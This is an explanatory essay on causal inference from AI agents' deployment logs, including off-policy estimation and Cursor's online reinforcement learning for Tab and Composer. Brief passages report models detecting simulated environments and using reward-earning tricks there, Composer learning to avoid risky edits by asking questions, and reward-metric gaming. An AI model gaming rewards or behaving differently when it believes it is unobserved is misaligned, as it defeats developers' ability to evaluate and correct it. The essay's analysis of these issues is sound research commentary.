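# Can AI agents learn cause and effect from real-world use?

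## What the objection says and why deployment might answer it

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents now do this in deployment, that is, in real work for real users rather than in training or testing. Researchers have long disputed whether a system that learned mostly from text can know enough about cause and effect to act well. Some now think deployment could supply what text leaves out, because a deployed agent acts and its logs can record what happens next.

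### Seeing and doing

Suppose that 200 people catch a cold, 100 of them young and 100 old, and that 80 of the young and 20 of the old take a herbal remedy that does nothing. Within a week, 90 percent of the young and 50 percent of the old recover, whether they took it or not. In total, 82 of the 100 people who took the remedy recover, compared with 58 of the 100 who didn't. The remedy appears to work because the young were both more likely to take it and more likely to recover. Statisticians call a common cause like age a confounder. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) also uses a drug, recovery and age to introduce the idea.

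If a doctor instead tosses a coin to decide whether each patient gets the remedy, each group will be about half young and half old, and about 70 percent of each will recover. The doctor has intervened, so the coin determines who takes the remedy and the patient's age does not. In the usual notation, the first count gives P(recovery | remedy) = 0.82, the chance of recovery among people observed taking the remedy. The coin toss gives P(recovery | do(remedy)) = 0.70, the chance of recovery when somebody makes people take it.

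If someone had recorded the ages, comparing young people with other young people would have shown the remedy's true effect without an experiment. But this works only if people already know to correct for age, and correlations do not always settle what to correct for. If A causes B and B causes C, the three show the same pattern of correlations as they would if B caused both A and C. Setting A by hand distinguishes the two cases, because C changes in the first but does not change in the second.

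### The objection

A model in training may read that an engineer restarted a server and the error went away. The model did not choose the restart, and it cannot try leaving the server alone. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) uses the notation above to argue that training on a fixed body of text captures P(Y | X), while an agent has to predict the results of its own actions, P(Y | do(X)). The paper concedes that a different design would not be enough to fix this, because even a system built specifically to simulate the world can pick up spurious correlations if it learns only by watching.

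Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also said they do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that models notice errors and change approach partway through a problem. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel added that critics who deny language models a "world model" define the term by how they think one has to be built and ignore what the models can do.

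Copying an expert can also lead a model to mistake its own choices for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the prize is in whichever box gets opened, which is correct as a prediction about the expert. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box chosen, the model computes P(θ = a | a) = 1, when the right answer is P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2.

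The fix is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize was, and to update only on what comes out of the box. In the paper's words, one "cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The error arises only when the expert knew a relevant fact that the model does not. Ordinary text often depends on such hidden facts. For example, an engineer who writes that the bug is in the parser has usually looked, but a model may write the same sentence without having looked.

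Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that stays close to optimal across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If robust action requires causal knowledge, and watching does not in general provide it, then a model that has only watched should fail when conditions change. This is probably the strongest version of the objection. However, the theorem covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as classifying an image, so it does not cover an agent that edits files. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for multi-step tasks in environments that the agent can observe completely. Neither result requires the knowledge to come from the agent's own experiments, so a sceptic who relies on them has to accept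 that a text-trained agent that does adapt widely has somehow acquired causal knowledge.

Roy and Parbhoo go further and argue that the usual ways of teaching a language model cannot separate causal structures that look alike. Their theorem shows that the scores a model gives a right and a wrong answer can differ by at most Bκ√(2δ). δ measures how much the two cases differ in the model's internal representation, while B and κ limit how strongly the model can respond to any difference. As the number of variables grows, δ shrinks towards zero, and so does the gap between the scores.

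I would not lean on this result very heavily if I were a sceptic. -->

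## When a logged action counts as an experiment

The doctor in the cold-remedy example needed a coin because any other way of choosing patients might have depended on their age. A language model has a similar source of randomness. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, based on its context, which is all the text it has to work from (instructions, the user's messages, the output of earlier commands). A random number generator then picks one. An agent given the same context twice may therefore run a project's tests before editing a file one time and start editing straight away the other, and only the random number accounts for the difference.

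A sampled action can be an intervention even if nobody planned an experiment. Let x be the context, a the action and Y the outcome. If x includes everything that shaped the choice of action, then P(Y | x, a) = P(Y | x, do(a)), so seeing the agent take the action in that context is as informative about the outcome as forcing it to. Schulte and Poupart (2024) prove in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that the two probabilities are equal whenever the learner can observe every direct cause of the action.

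They illustrate the point with hockey. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalie is injured. The player and the goalie are each healthy half the time. A coach who cannot see injuries notices that half of all close shots go in, and expects the same after ordering every player who is close to shoot. Only a quarter of those shots will score, because half of the shooters are now injured. Players who know their own health do not make this mistake, because a healthy player near the goal has a one-half chance of scoring whether the player or the coach chose the shot.

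Schulte and Poupart conclude that an agent learning from its own experience is in the player's position, because it is aware of the causes of its own actions. A developer who trains a language model on its logs shares that position only if the logs contain exactly what the model had in its context. If they leave out something that affected both the action and the outcome, the developer is in the position of the coach, who doesn't know everything that influenced the player's actions.

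### What the log has to contain

Three conditions must hold before a developer can infer cause and effect from a log. The log must record everything that influenced the choice. Each action being compared must have had some chance of happening in that context. The developer must also know that chance, which statisticians call the propensity.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 programming tasks, half of them easy and half hard. Running the tests first raises its success rate from 0.8 to 0.9 on easy tasks and from 0.3 to 0.5 on hard ones. In one case, the agent decides at random, with even odds, whether to run them. In the other, users decide, and they ask for tests on 80 percent of the hard tasks and 20 percent of the easy ones.

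| Who decides | Tests first? | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, at random | Yes | 225 of 250 | 125 of 250 | 0.70 |
| Agent, at random | No | 200 of 250 | 75 of 250 | 0.55 |
| Users | Yes | 90 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 0.58 |
| Users | No | 320 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

When the agent decides at random whether to run tests, comparing the logged outcomes gives the true average benefit of 15 percentage points. When users decide, tests appear to do harm, because users mostly ask for them on tasks that are likely to fail anyway. Recording the users' requests would not help if the agent always runs tests when asked and never otherwise, because tasks with similar requests would then all get the same action, leaving nothing to compare. The developer needs either data on the difficulty of the tasks or some randomness in how the agent responds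 to requests.

### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Given such a log, a developer can estimate how well a different policy would have done. (A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.) The estimate is:

V = (1/n) Σ r · π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

The sum runs over all n logged tasks. For each task, x is the context, a is the action the agent took, and r is the reward (in this example, 1 for success and 0 for failure). π_old(a | x) is the probability the deployed policy gave that action, and π_new(a | x) is the probability the candidate policy would have given it. V estimates the average reward the candidate would have earned.

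Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, give this formula for losses instead of rewards and build a learning method on it, intended for search engines, advertising and recommendation. An advertising log, for example, records whether a user clicked on the advert the system displayed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler sees the payout only for the lever they pull.

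Dividing by π_old corrects for how often the old policy chose each action. Suppose the log in which users decided whether to run tests also records whether each task was easy or hard. To estimate the success rate of a policy that always runs tests, the developer counts each of the 90 tested easy successes five times (1/0.2) and each of the 200 tested hard successes 1.25 times (1/0.8). That comes to 700 successes in 1,000 tasks, or 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.55 for a policy that never runs tests. Both estimates match the randomised experiment. The developer can also use the log to estimate the success rate of an untried policy that runs tests only on hard tasks, which comes to 0.65.

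If the log omits difficulty, the developer sees only that half of all tasks had tests, and divides everything by 0.5, which is the wrong propensity. The formula then gives 0.58 with tests and 0.70 without, the same misleading figures as before.

Even perfect randomisation leaves open whether a particular failure would have been a success under a different action. Schulte and Poupart separate this hindsight question from the question of what would happen under a different action. On the hard tasks above, 70 percent fail without tests and 50 percent fail with them. If tests rescue some tasks and never spoil any, they would have saved 29 percent of the failures that occurred without them. If tests also use up time and ruin tasks that would otherwise have worked, they could have saved as many as 71 percent. The log would be the same in both cases, so a developer can learn from it that tests help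 on average, but not whether their absence caused a particular failure.

### When the agent hardly ever varies

If an agent always runs tests, its log provides no evidence about what happens when it skips them. According to Swaminathan and Joachims, if the policy that produced a log never tries some actions, it is easy to construct cases where learning from that log goes wrong no matter how much data there is. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) states formally that the old policy must give some probability to every action the new policy might take.

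A tiny probability of taking an action is nearly as bad as none. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of skipping the tests on each task. In an estimate of the success rate for a policy that never runs tests, each untested success counts 1,000 times, so the estimate from 1,000 tasks equals the number of untested successes. That is usually 0 or 1, while the true rate is 0.55. If the chance of skipping were 50%, the typical error over 1,000 tasks would be about 0.03. At 1 in 1,000, reaching that error would take roughly 690,000 tasks.

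This problem is probably common, because developers have reasons to want predictable agents. Many lower the sampling "temperature", which makes the agent favour the most likely choices more strongly, and at zero its choices have no randomness. Another reason to avoid random variation in real tasks is that someone gets the worse action.

Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. In the log where users decided, a cap of 2 would lower the estimated value of always testing from 0.70 to 0.43 and that of never testing from 0.55 to 0.46, reversing their ranking. Their method also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so that training favors a policy it can evaluate well over one that had a few lucky results. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* also lists a "doubly robust" method, which predicts the reward of each action with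 a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors.

The developer's reward scale also matters. If success scores 0 and failure scores −1, a policy that avoids every action in the log gets a weight of zero for every logged action and a total of 0, which is a perfect score. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore shift the scale so that such a policy gets the worst possible score.

Language models add another difficulty because their actions are long strings of text. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a new version gives each of 500 pieces a probability just 1 percent higher than the old version did, the weight on the whole message is about 145. Many different commands would also run the same tests, so the probability of the one command in the log is only part of the propensity to run tests, which is what the developer needs. The developer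 could estimate that propensity by sampling the same version many times from the same context and counting how often it runs tests.

These problems shrink when the policy under study also produced the data, because every weight is then 1 and V is the average reward. This is one reason to prefer on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that the developer is updating, and to collect fresh data after each update.

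### When people have a hand in the action

Users often know things that they do not type. For example, a user may be fairly sure that the bug is in the parser but say only that the program crashes. This alone does not spoil the experiment. The agent's random choice cannot depend on facts it cannot see, so those facts even out between tasks with tests and tasks without, as the patients' ages did between the doctor's two groups. However, users can spoil the experiment by acting on what they know.

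Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. Imagine that the agent proposes tests on a random half of the 1,000 tasks, and that users agree on every easy task but refuse on half of the hard ones, where the tests are slow. If the developer compares tasks by whether tests actually ran, success is 0.77 with tests and 0.50 without. This gap of 0.27 is nearly double the true benefit, because the users' refusals moved hard tasks out of the tested group. If the developer instead compares tasks by whether the agent proposed tests, success is 0.65 with a proposal and 0.55 without. This comparison gives a sound estimate of the effect of proposing tests to these users, but not of the effect of running them.

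A similar problem arises when a user edits a command before it runs. The logged text is then partly the user's, so the model's probability for it is no longer the probability that it would be produced. The developer should log the model's original text, the user's version and the result separately. The same care is needed when a developer adds a filter that shows only the highest-scoring of several generated answers, because the model's probability for that answer is no longer the probability that it would be shown.

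Logs that humans wrote are the hardest case because they rarely contain the writer's reasons and never contain propensities. Schulte and Poupart borrow an example in which drivers brake when the tail lights ahead come on, but a drone overhead records only where the cars are. A system that learns from the drone's footage sees the braking but not the lights that caused it. The exception is when the learner can see everything the human saw. The Go program AlphaGo could begin with records of expert games because the whole position is visible on the board.

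Logs from other language models fall in between. The context may lack instructions that the other model's developer kept private, and the probabilities of the model's actions are usually missing. Some researchers train on such conversations, and their results can be useful, but the causal guarantee for an agent's own sampled actions does not automatically apply to these logs.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

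In the examples so far, the developer drew the wrong conclusion, but the model can also draw one during a task. In the example of the prize and the frog, it treated its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and show how it builds up when the model has many chances to learn.

They simulated a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model imitates this expert without knowing which lever is best. Say it happens to pull lever 3 and wins nothing. With θ for the best lever, a for the pull and o for the result, there are two ways to update:

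- Treating the pull as the expert's: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- Treating the pull as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the term P(a | θ), which counts the pull itself as evidence. The model initially gave lever 3 a 20 percent chance of being the best. With the term, the losing pull raises that chance to 33 percent, because an expert would probably have had a good reason to pull lever 3. Without the term, the chance correctly falls to 8 percent.

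Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. When the model treated its pulls as the expert's, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same bad lever 19 times. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several levers in all three runs and ended up mostly pulling the best one. Three runs per method can only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic above explains it.

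The same thing can happen in text. An agent that guesses the bug is in the parser may then treat its guess as if an engineer had checked and written it, and keep looking there. The paper also warns that if a developer adds a model's output to the training text as ordinary text, retraining will only confirm the model's biases. This matters for deployment because the simplest way to reuse an agent's old transcripts is to train it to imitate them. Reinforcement learning avoids this error by treating actions as choices to score by their results, rather than as evidence about the world.

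As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what an expert would do, then samples its own action and continues from there. An expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done at that point, and the less probability the model gave to that action, the more training penalises it. The model learns from observations, such as the output of a command, in the ordinary way, by predicting what appeared. Over many tasks, this training teaches the model to treat its own past actions as interventions.

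Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because once the model departs from the recording, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. The paper left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. It also acknowledges that the delusion matters little when observations are informative enough. For example, a coding agent that reads an error message pointing to another file has strong evidence against its own guess. The problem is probably worse in conversations, where the facts may never come up.

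In June 2026 Nando de Freitas, a co-author of the paper, proposed agents that learn causally from continual interaction. This would replace today's sequence of pretraining on text, further training, reinforcement learning, and the software that connects a model to its tools, according to the summary on the website backlist, *AI training is stuck in a Frankenstein multi-stage local minimum*. A "local minimum" is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. With continual interaction, much more of the data would come from the agent's own actions, which would remove the expert's hidden reasons. But interaction would not by itself make the agent try alternatives, and an agent that always does the same thing learns little about what else might have worked.

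### Why developers still run A/B tests

In an A/B test, the developer assigns each user at random to one of two versions of a system and compares the results. Swaminathan and Joachims explain that this is the usual way to choose between a few candidates because the data on each version comes from its own use, so nobody has to reweight a log that another version produced. The developer sets the odds of assignment, so they are known exactly. The comparison remains fair even if users hide what they know, edit commands or refuse them, as long as the developer counts everyone under the version they were assigned. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has reported such tests on its own models.

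The method has limits. To reliably detect a rise in success from 70 to 72 percent, a developer needs roughly 8,000 independent tasks per version, and more if the same users supply many of them. Each test compares only the versions in it, whereas a developer can use one well-randomised log to evaluate many policies. Users can also affect one another's results. If two colleagues use different versions of the agent on the same code, a mistake by one agent may make the other's task harder.

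An A/B test also teaches the developer more than it teaches the model. The developer learns that version B solved more tasks than version A, but the versions may have differed in thousands of actions, and the result does not show which of them helped. The test also doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer then keeps B and drops A, the test has informed only one choice between two finished models. For the model itself to learn that running tests first helps on hard tasks, the developer has to train it on the individual actions, with their contexts, probabilities and outcomes.

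## Reinforcement learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor is the best-documented case of a company training models on its users' reactions. It has described how it trains Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that works through whole tasks. Both use online reinforcement learning, in which the developer repeatedly deploys a model, scores what it does in real use and updates it. Tab's training is easier to follow because Tab takes one action at a time and the user reacts within seconds.

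### The reward for a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Constant suggestions would distract people, and often the code contains too little information for any model to predict the next edit. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used a small statistical model to score each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15 percent. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so that the decision could draw on what it had learned about code.

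Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 0.4 chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, which is better than showing nothing. With a 0.1 chance, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The break-even chance is 0.25, and a developer could move it to any threshold t by setting the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

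The developer also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Tab's training that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule counts a suggestion as rejected even if the programmer likes the idea and types it out by hand.

### From reactions to new weights

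Cursor turns these rewards into new weights with a policy gradient, a formula for the change in the weights that would raise the average reward fastest. With w for the weights and the same x, a and r as before for the context, action and reward, it is:

∇J(w) = E[ r · ∇ log π_w(a | x) ]

J(w) is the average reward of the policy with weights w. Moving the weights a small step in the direction ∇ log π_w(a | x) makes action a more likely in context x. Because this direction is multiplied by the reward, the update makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative one less likely. E is the average over requests and the actions the current policy takes.

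Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive in similar situations and that Tab shows a suggestion in half of them. If users accept 40 percent, the 200 acceptances add 150 to the total reward and the 300 rejections subtract 75. The total is +75, so training makes suggestions more likely in such situations. If users accept only 10 percent, the total is −75 and training makes suggestions less likely. The developer doesn't have to specify the chance of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model forms some internal estimate of it, or at least of whether it exceeds 25 percent, but they leave that to the training.

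Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the more common setup, in which a separate reward model scores each answer. Tab uses the user's own reaction as the score, so it has no reward model that could be inaccurate.

The formula is correct only if the actions come from the policy that the developer is updating. Suppose an update cuts the chance of showing one kind of suggestion from 50 percent to 10 percent. The old log contains five times as many of those suggestions as the new version would show, so a second update from the same log would give them five times too much influence. Cursor deploys the new version and collects fresh data rather than reweighting the old log.

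When Jackson and colleagues described the system, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million would arrive in that time, although Tab makes no suggestion for some of them. They wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

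### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to 12 September 2025, made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Cursor did not publish the old accept rate. If it was 25 percent, 1,000 suggestions from the old model would compare with the new model as follows:

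| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 250 | 253 |
| Rejected | 750 | 537 |
| Total reward (simplified) | 0 | 55 |

Showing 210 fewer suggestions accounts for 52.5 of the 55 points of extra reward, and the additional acceptances account for fewer than 3. A higher starting rate would change these numbers, but most of the extra reward would still come from showing fewer suggestions.

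Cursor could have achieved almost the same improvement by keeping the old model and hiding suggestions that users were certain to reject. Hiding 210 of every 1,000 would have raised the accept rate by 27 percent. The new model may therefore have learned to recognise hopeless suggestions without getting any better at writing good ones. Or it may have withheld some suggestions that users would have accepted and made up for them by writing better ones elsewhere. The two published figures fit either explanation.

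Programmers still benefit from reading 28 percent fewer bad suggestions. Knowing when not to make a suggestion is also a skill, and a model could hardly learn it from finished code, which does not record when a suggestion would have been unwelcome. But a 28 percent higher accept rate does not mean 28 percent more useful code.

### Silence produces no feedback

When Tab shows nothing, the log doesn't show whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. This is the bandit feedback problem described in the previous section. Training makes it worse because rejections correct a model that suggests too much, but a model that suggests too little gets no feedback on the suggestions it withholds.

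Suppose again that users would accept 40 percent of suggestions, but that Tab now makes one in only 1 percent of requests. It then gets ten reactions, rather than 500, from 1,000 requests. If users happen to accept two or fewer of the ten, the total reward is negative and training makes the model suggest even less often. The total is negative about one time in six with ten reactions, but almost never with 500.

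The same problem arises when the world changes. Programmers may have rejected Tab's suggestions for a new software library because the model had not learned to use it. If Tab was then trained to withhold those suggestions, users may have few chances to show that they are worth having once a later version can use the library well.

A developer could show suggestions in a small random share of the situations where the model would normally be silent. Each such suggestion with a 0.1 chance of acceptance would reduce reward by 0.15 on average and interrupt the programmer. The developer could also have the model write a suggestion without displaying it and compare it with what the user types next. This would not disturb the user, but it measures what people do without help, and some would have accepted a different solution if they had seen it. Jackson and colleagues do not describe either method.

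### Composer and the case for real users

Composer can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, so the actions that lead to a result are far more varied than Tab's. Cursor trains it mainly in simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on a large amount of code. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in copies of the environment users work in, with several rollouts, or complete attempts from the first action to the outcome, for each task.

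In March 2026, Cursor described a second stage that uses real work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The person decides what to ask for, interrupts, changes their mind and judges the result. A developer can train another model to play the user, but Composer would then also learn from that model's mistakes about people.

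Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and behave differently there, using tricks that earn more reward. Training on real sessions removes this difference because the model learns in the setting where people use it.

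Each round of this training takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software in the editor and on Cursor's servers turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
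5. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint, and the next round begins.

The tests in the fourth step include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions with the product. Its tasks are larger and vaguer than those in the best-known public benchmarks. According to the technical report, the median task involves 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of the public test SWE-bench. These tests matter because users' reactions could improve on average while some rarer ability gets worse.

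Users currently react within about an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects reactions to slow as agents take on longer tasks. The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, but Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and need large batches of data to make progress. Cassano called the process inefficient because processors sit idle for long periods while the company waits for new data. In simulation, a developer can also have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a real request allows only one attempt.

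The reward is harder to interpret than Tab's. A session may contain 50 steps, and if a user complains at the end, the complaint alone does not show which step caused it. The simplest policy gradient gives every action in the session the same reward, so it needs many sessions to separate useful actions from harmful ones. Cursor wrote when it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 that assigning credit was becoming harder because a rollout could now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

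### Small gains in an A/B test

Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5 behind "Auto", the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3 percent less time for results.

Cursor did not publish the starting levels, the number of users or the margins of error. If 10 percent of requests had previously led to a dissatisfied message, and the change is relative, the improvement would be about three fewer such messages per 1,000 requests. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 140,000 independent requests per version, which a company with Cursor's traffic can easily collect. The small size of the effects is therefore no reason to dismiss them as chance.

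Like Tab's accept rate, the first measure can rise without the agent writing better code. Suppose that 800 of an agent's 1,000 edits stayed in the code. If the agent made the same edits but left out 22 that users would have removed, the share would rise by 2.25 percent, almost exactly the reported gain. Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions, which Cursor noticed and corrected. The drop in dissatisfied messages makes it less likely that caution explains the whole improvement, because users tend to complain when they don't get an edit they wanted.

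Cursor has not said exactly how it calculates Composer's reward. Cassano mentioned only signals that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced, and Jackson and colleagues add that part of the reward comes from the model's edits. If the reward included the same measures as the A/B test, the test shows that training improved the measures it was meant to improve. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs found a month later, would be stronger evidence that the model's work improved.

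Remaining in the code is at least a more demanding test of a suggestion than being accepted. In a later account of its A/B tests, Cursor defines a "Keep Rate" as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. This gives users time to notice and remove an edit that breaks something. But code can also remain because nobody looks at it, or be removed because the user changed the plan.

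The gains from simulated training look much larger. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, and Composer 2, which Cursor built from it, scored 61.3. These scores measure something different from the A/B test, so the two can't be compared directly, and the increase also includes the effect of additional training on code. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor, also described training on live use as secondary, calling it "the cherry on top". Cassano explained that it cannot create a model from scratch, because people will not use a bad model and so will not give it feedback.

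### The later Grok models

Cursor made its next models with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the first of the jointly made models, released in July, used trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work with code. Its reinforcement learning took place in constructed environments, on problems so hard that even the best models failed at them. *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, describes new example sessions that Grok 4.5 generated and a wide range of constructed agent tasks.

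Neither announcement mentions updating the model every few hours from users' reactions. Cursor may have continued these updates without saying so, or may have found that its models learned more from hard constructed problems. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026 and kept the software that connects the model to its tools. No public evidence shows whether Composer's five-hour cycle survived these changes.

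The large dataset behind Grok 4.5 also differs in kind from what Tab and Composer learned from, because it includes the actions of human developers. If the model learned by predicting these records, as language models usually do, the problem of hidden reasons from the previous section applies. More data from deployment does not necessarily include more data about the effects of the model's own actions.

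### Knowledge of users and knowledge of code

Tab's training provides interventional experience, meaning data in which a learner acts and then observes what its action caused. The model shows a suggestion, partly at random, and the log records the user's reaction. Over many requests, the model learns something close to P(accepted | x, do(show)), which is the kind of knowledge that critics say cannot be learned from text alone.

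However, this is knowledge about people more than about software. A suggestion that causes a crash next week earns the same reward as one that works, as long as the user accepts both. Cursor itself points out in a study of agent use that acceptance depends on the user's threshold for accepting code as well as on the output. Junior developers are more likely to accept code from Tab, and senior developers are more likely to accept it from agents. A model could therefore earn more reward by making more suggestions in code that looks like a beginner's, without improving their quality.

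Composer's rewards probably depend more on whether the code works, since users tend to remove or complain about code that fails. Cursor has not shown that the model learned anything about code that applies in new situations. Cursor says it uses CursorBench to check that the model does not get worse, but it gives no scores from before and after the live training. A more informative experiment would train two copies of Composer with equal computing power, one on users' reactions and one in simulation, and then give both a programming library that neither had seen. If the copy trained on users' reactions predicted the effects of its edits better with that library, it would have learned something about software as well as about Cursor's customers.

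## Learning from user replies and tool results

A programmer who rejects a suggestion from Tab gives Cursor one bit of information, but someone who replies to an agent in words can give much more. A user who writes "You should have checked the file first" tells the agent that it acted badly and names a better action. Tools also return feedback, such as a passing test or an error message that points to a faulty line. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups found ways to use such feedback to update a model's weights, but they tested most of these methods on old logs or simulated users.

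### How good the action was and what should change

An evaluative signal shows how good an action was, and a directive signal shows what should change. "Thanks, looks good" and a passing test are only evaluative, while the complaint about the file is both.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much directive feedback, which tells a model how to fix an error, helps. They took answers to hard questions and had a language model plant an error in each, for example by reversing a condition in a program. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then tried to repair the answers. It fixed 49 percent with no feedback, 60 percent when told only that something was wrong, 66 percent when told what was wrong, and 81 percent when told how to fix it. A language model also wrote the feedback, and real users are often vaguer.

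A model can use a correction like this within the same conversation, but its weights stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake with the next user. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning over whole conversations taught models to revise well after a critique but hardly improved their first attempts. The problem is smaller for tool results, because an agent can run the tests again next time, while a user's correction usually comes only after the user has seen the mistake.

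### Scoring a response in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a method that needs neither a reward nor a judge. It uses self-distillation, which trains a model to act without some information as it would act with it. Here the information is the user's next message. The method splits each conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the history up to and including the request, y is the model's response and o is the user's next message.

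In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The training software shows the model the history again, this time with the complaint and a note that this future message should guide the answer. The model does not write a new answer. It computes how probable each token of the old one would have been if it had known about the complaint. Token y_i then gets this score, called an advantage:

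A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here y_<i stands for the tokens before y_i. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, and gives it 0.03 when the complaint is in its context. The comma's advantage is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its advantage is about +0.1. The update is a policy gradient like Tab's, except that each token has its own score instead of sharing one reward for the whole response. Training therefore makes the comma much less likely and barely changes the probability of "YES". On average, this is the same as moving the model's probabilities towards those it would have with the follow-up in its context.

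Replies unrelated to the response have little effect. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores. When the user instead asked for 27 times 4, the scores stayed close to zero.

The note that introduces the follow-up matters because the method works only if the model reads a complaint as advice. Suppose a model gives long answers half the time, and users complain after 80 percent of the long ones and 5 percent of the short ones. Given a complaint, the probability that the answer was long is 94 percent. If the model read the complaint as evidence about which answer it had given, the complaint would therefore make long answers more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the scores track the user's unstated preferences, but only under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model reads those replies.

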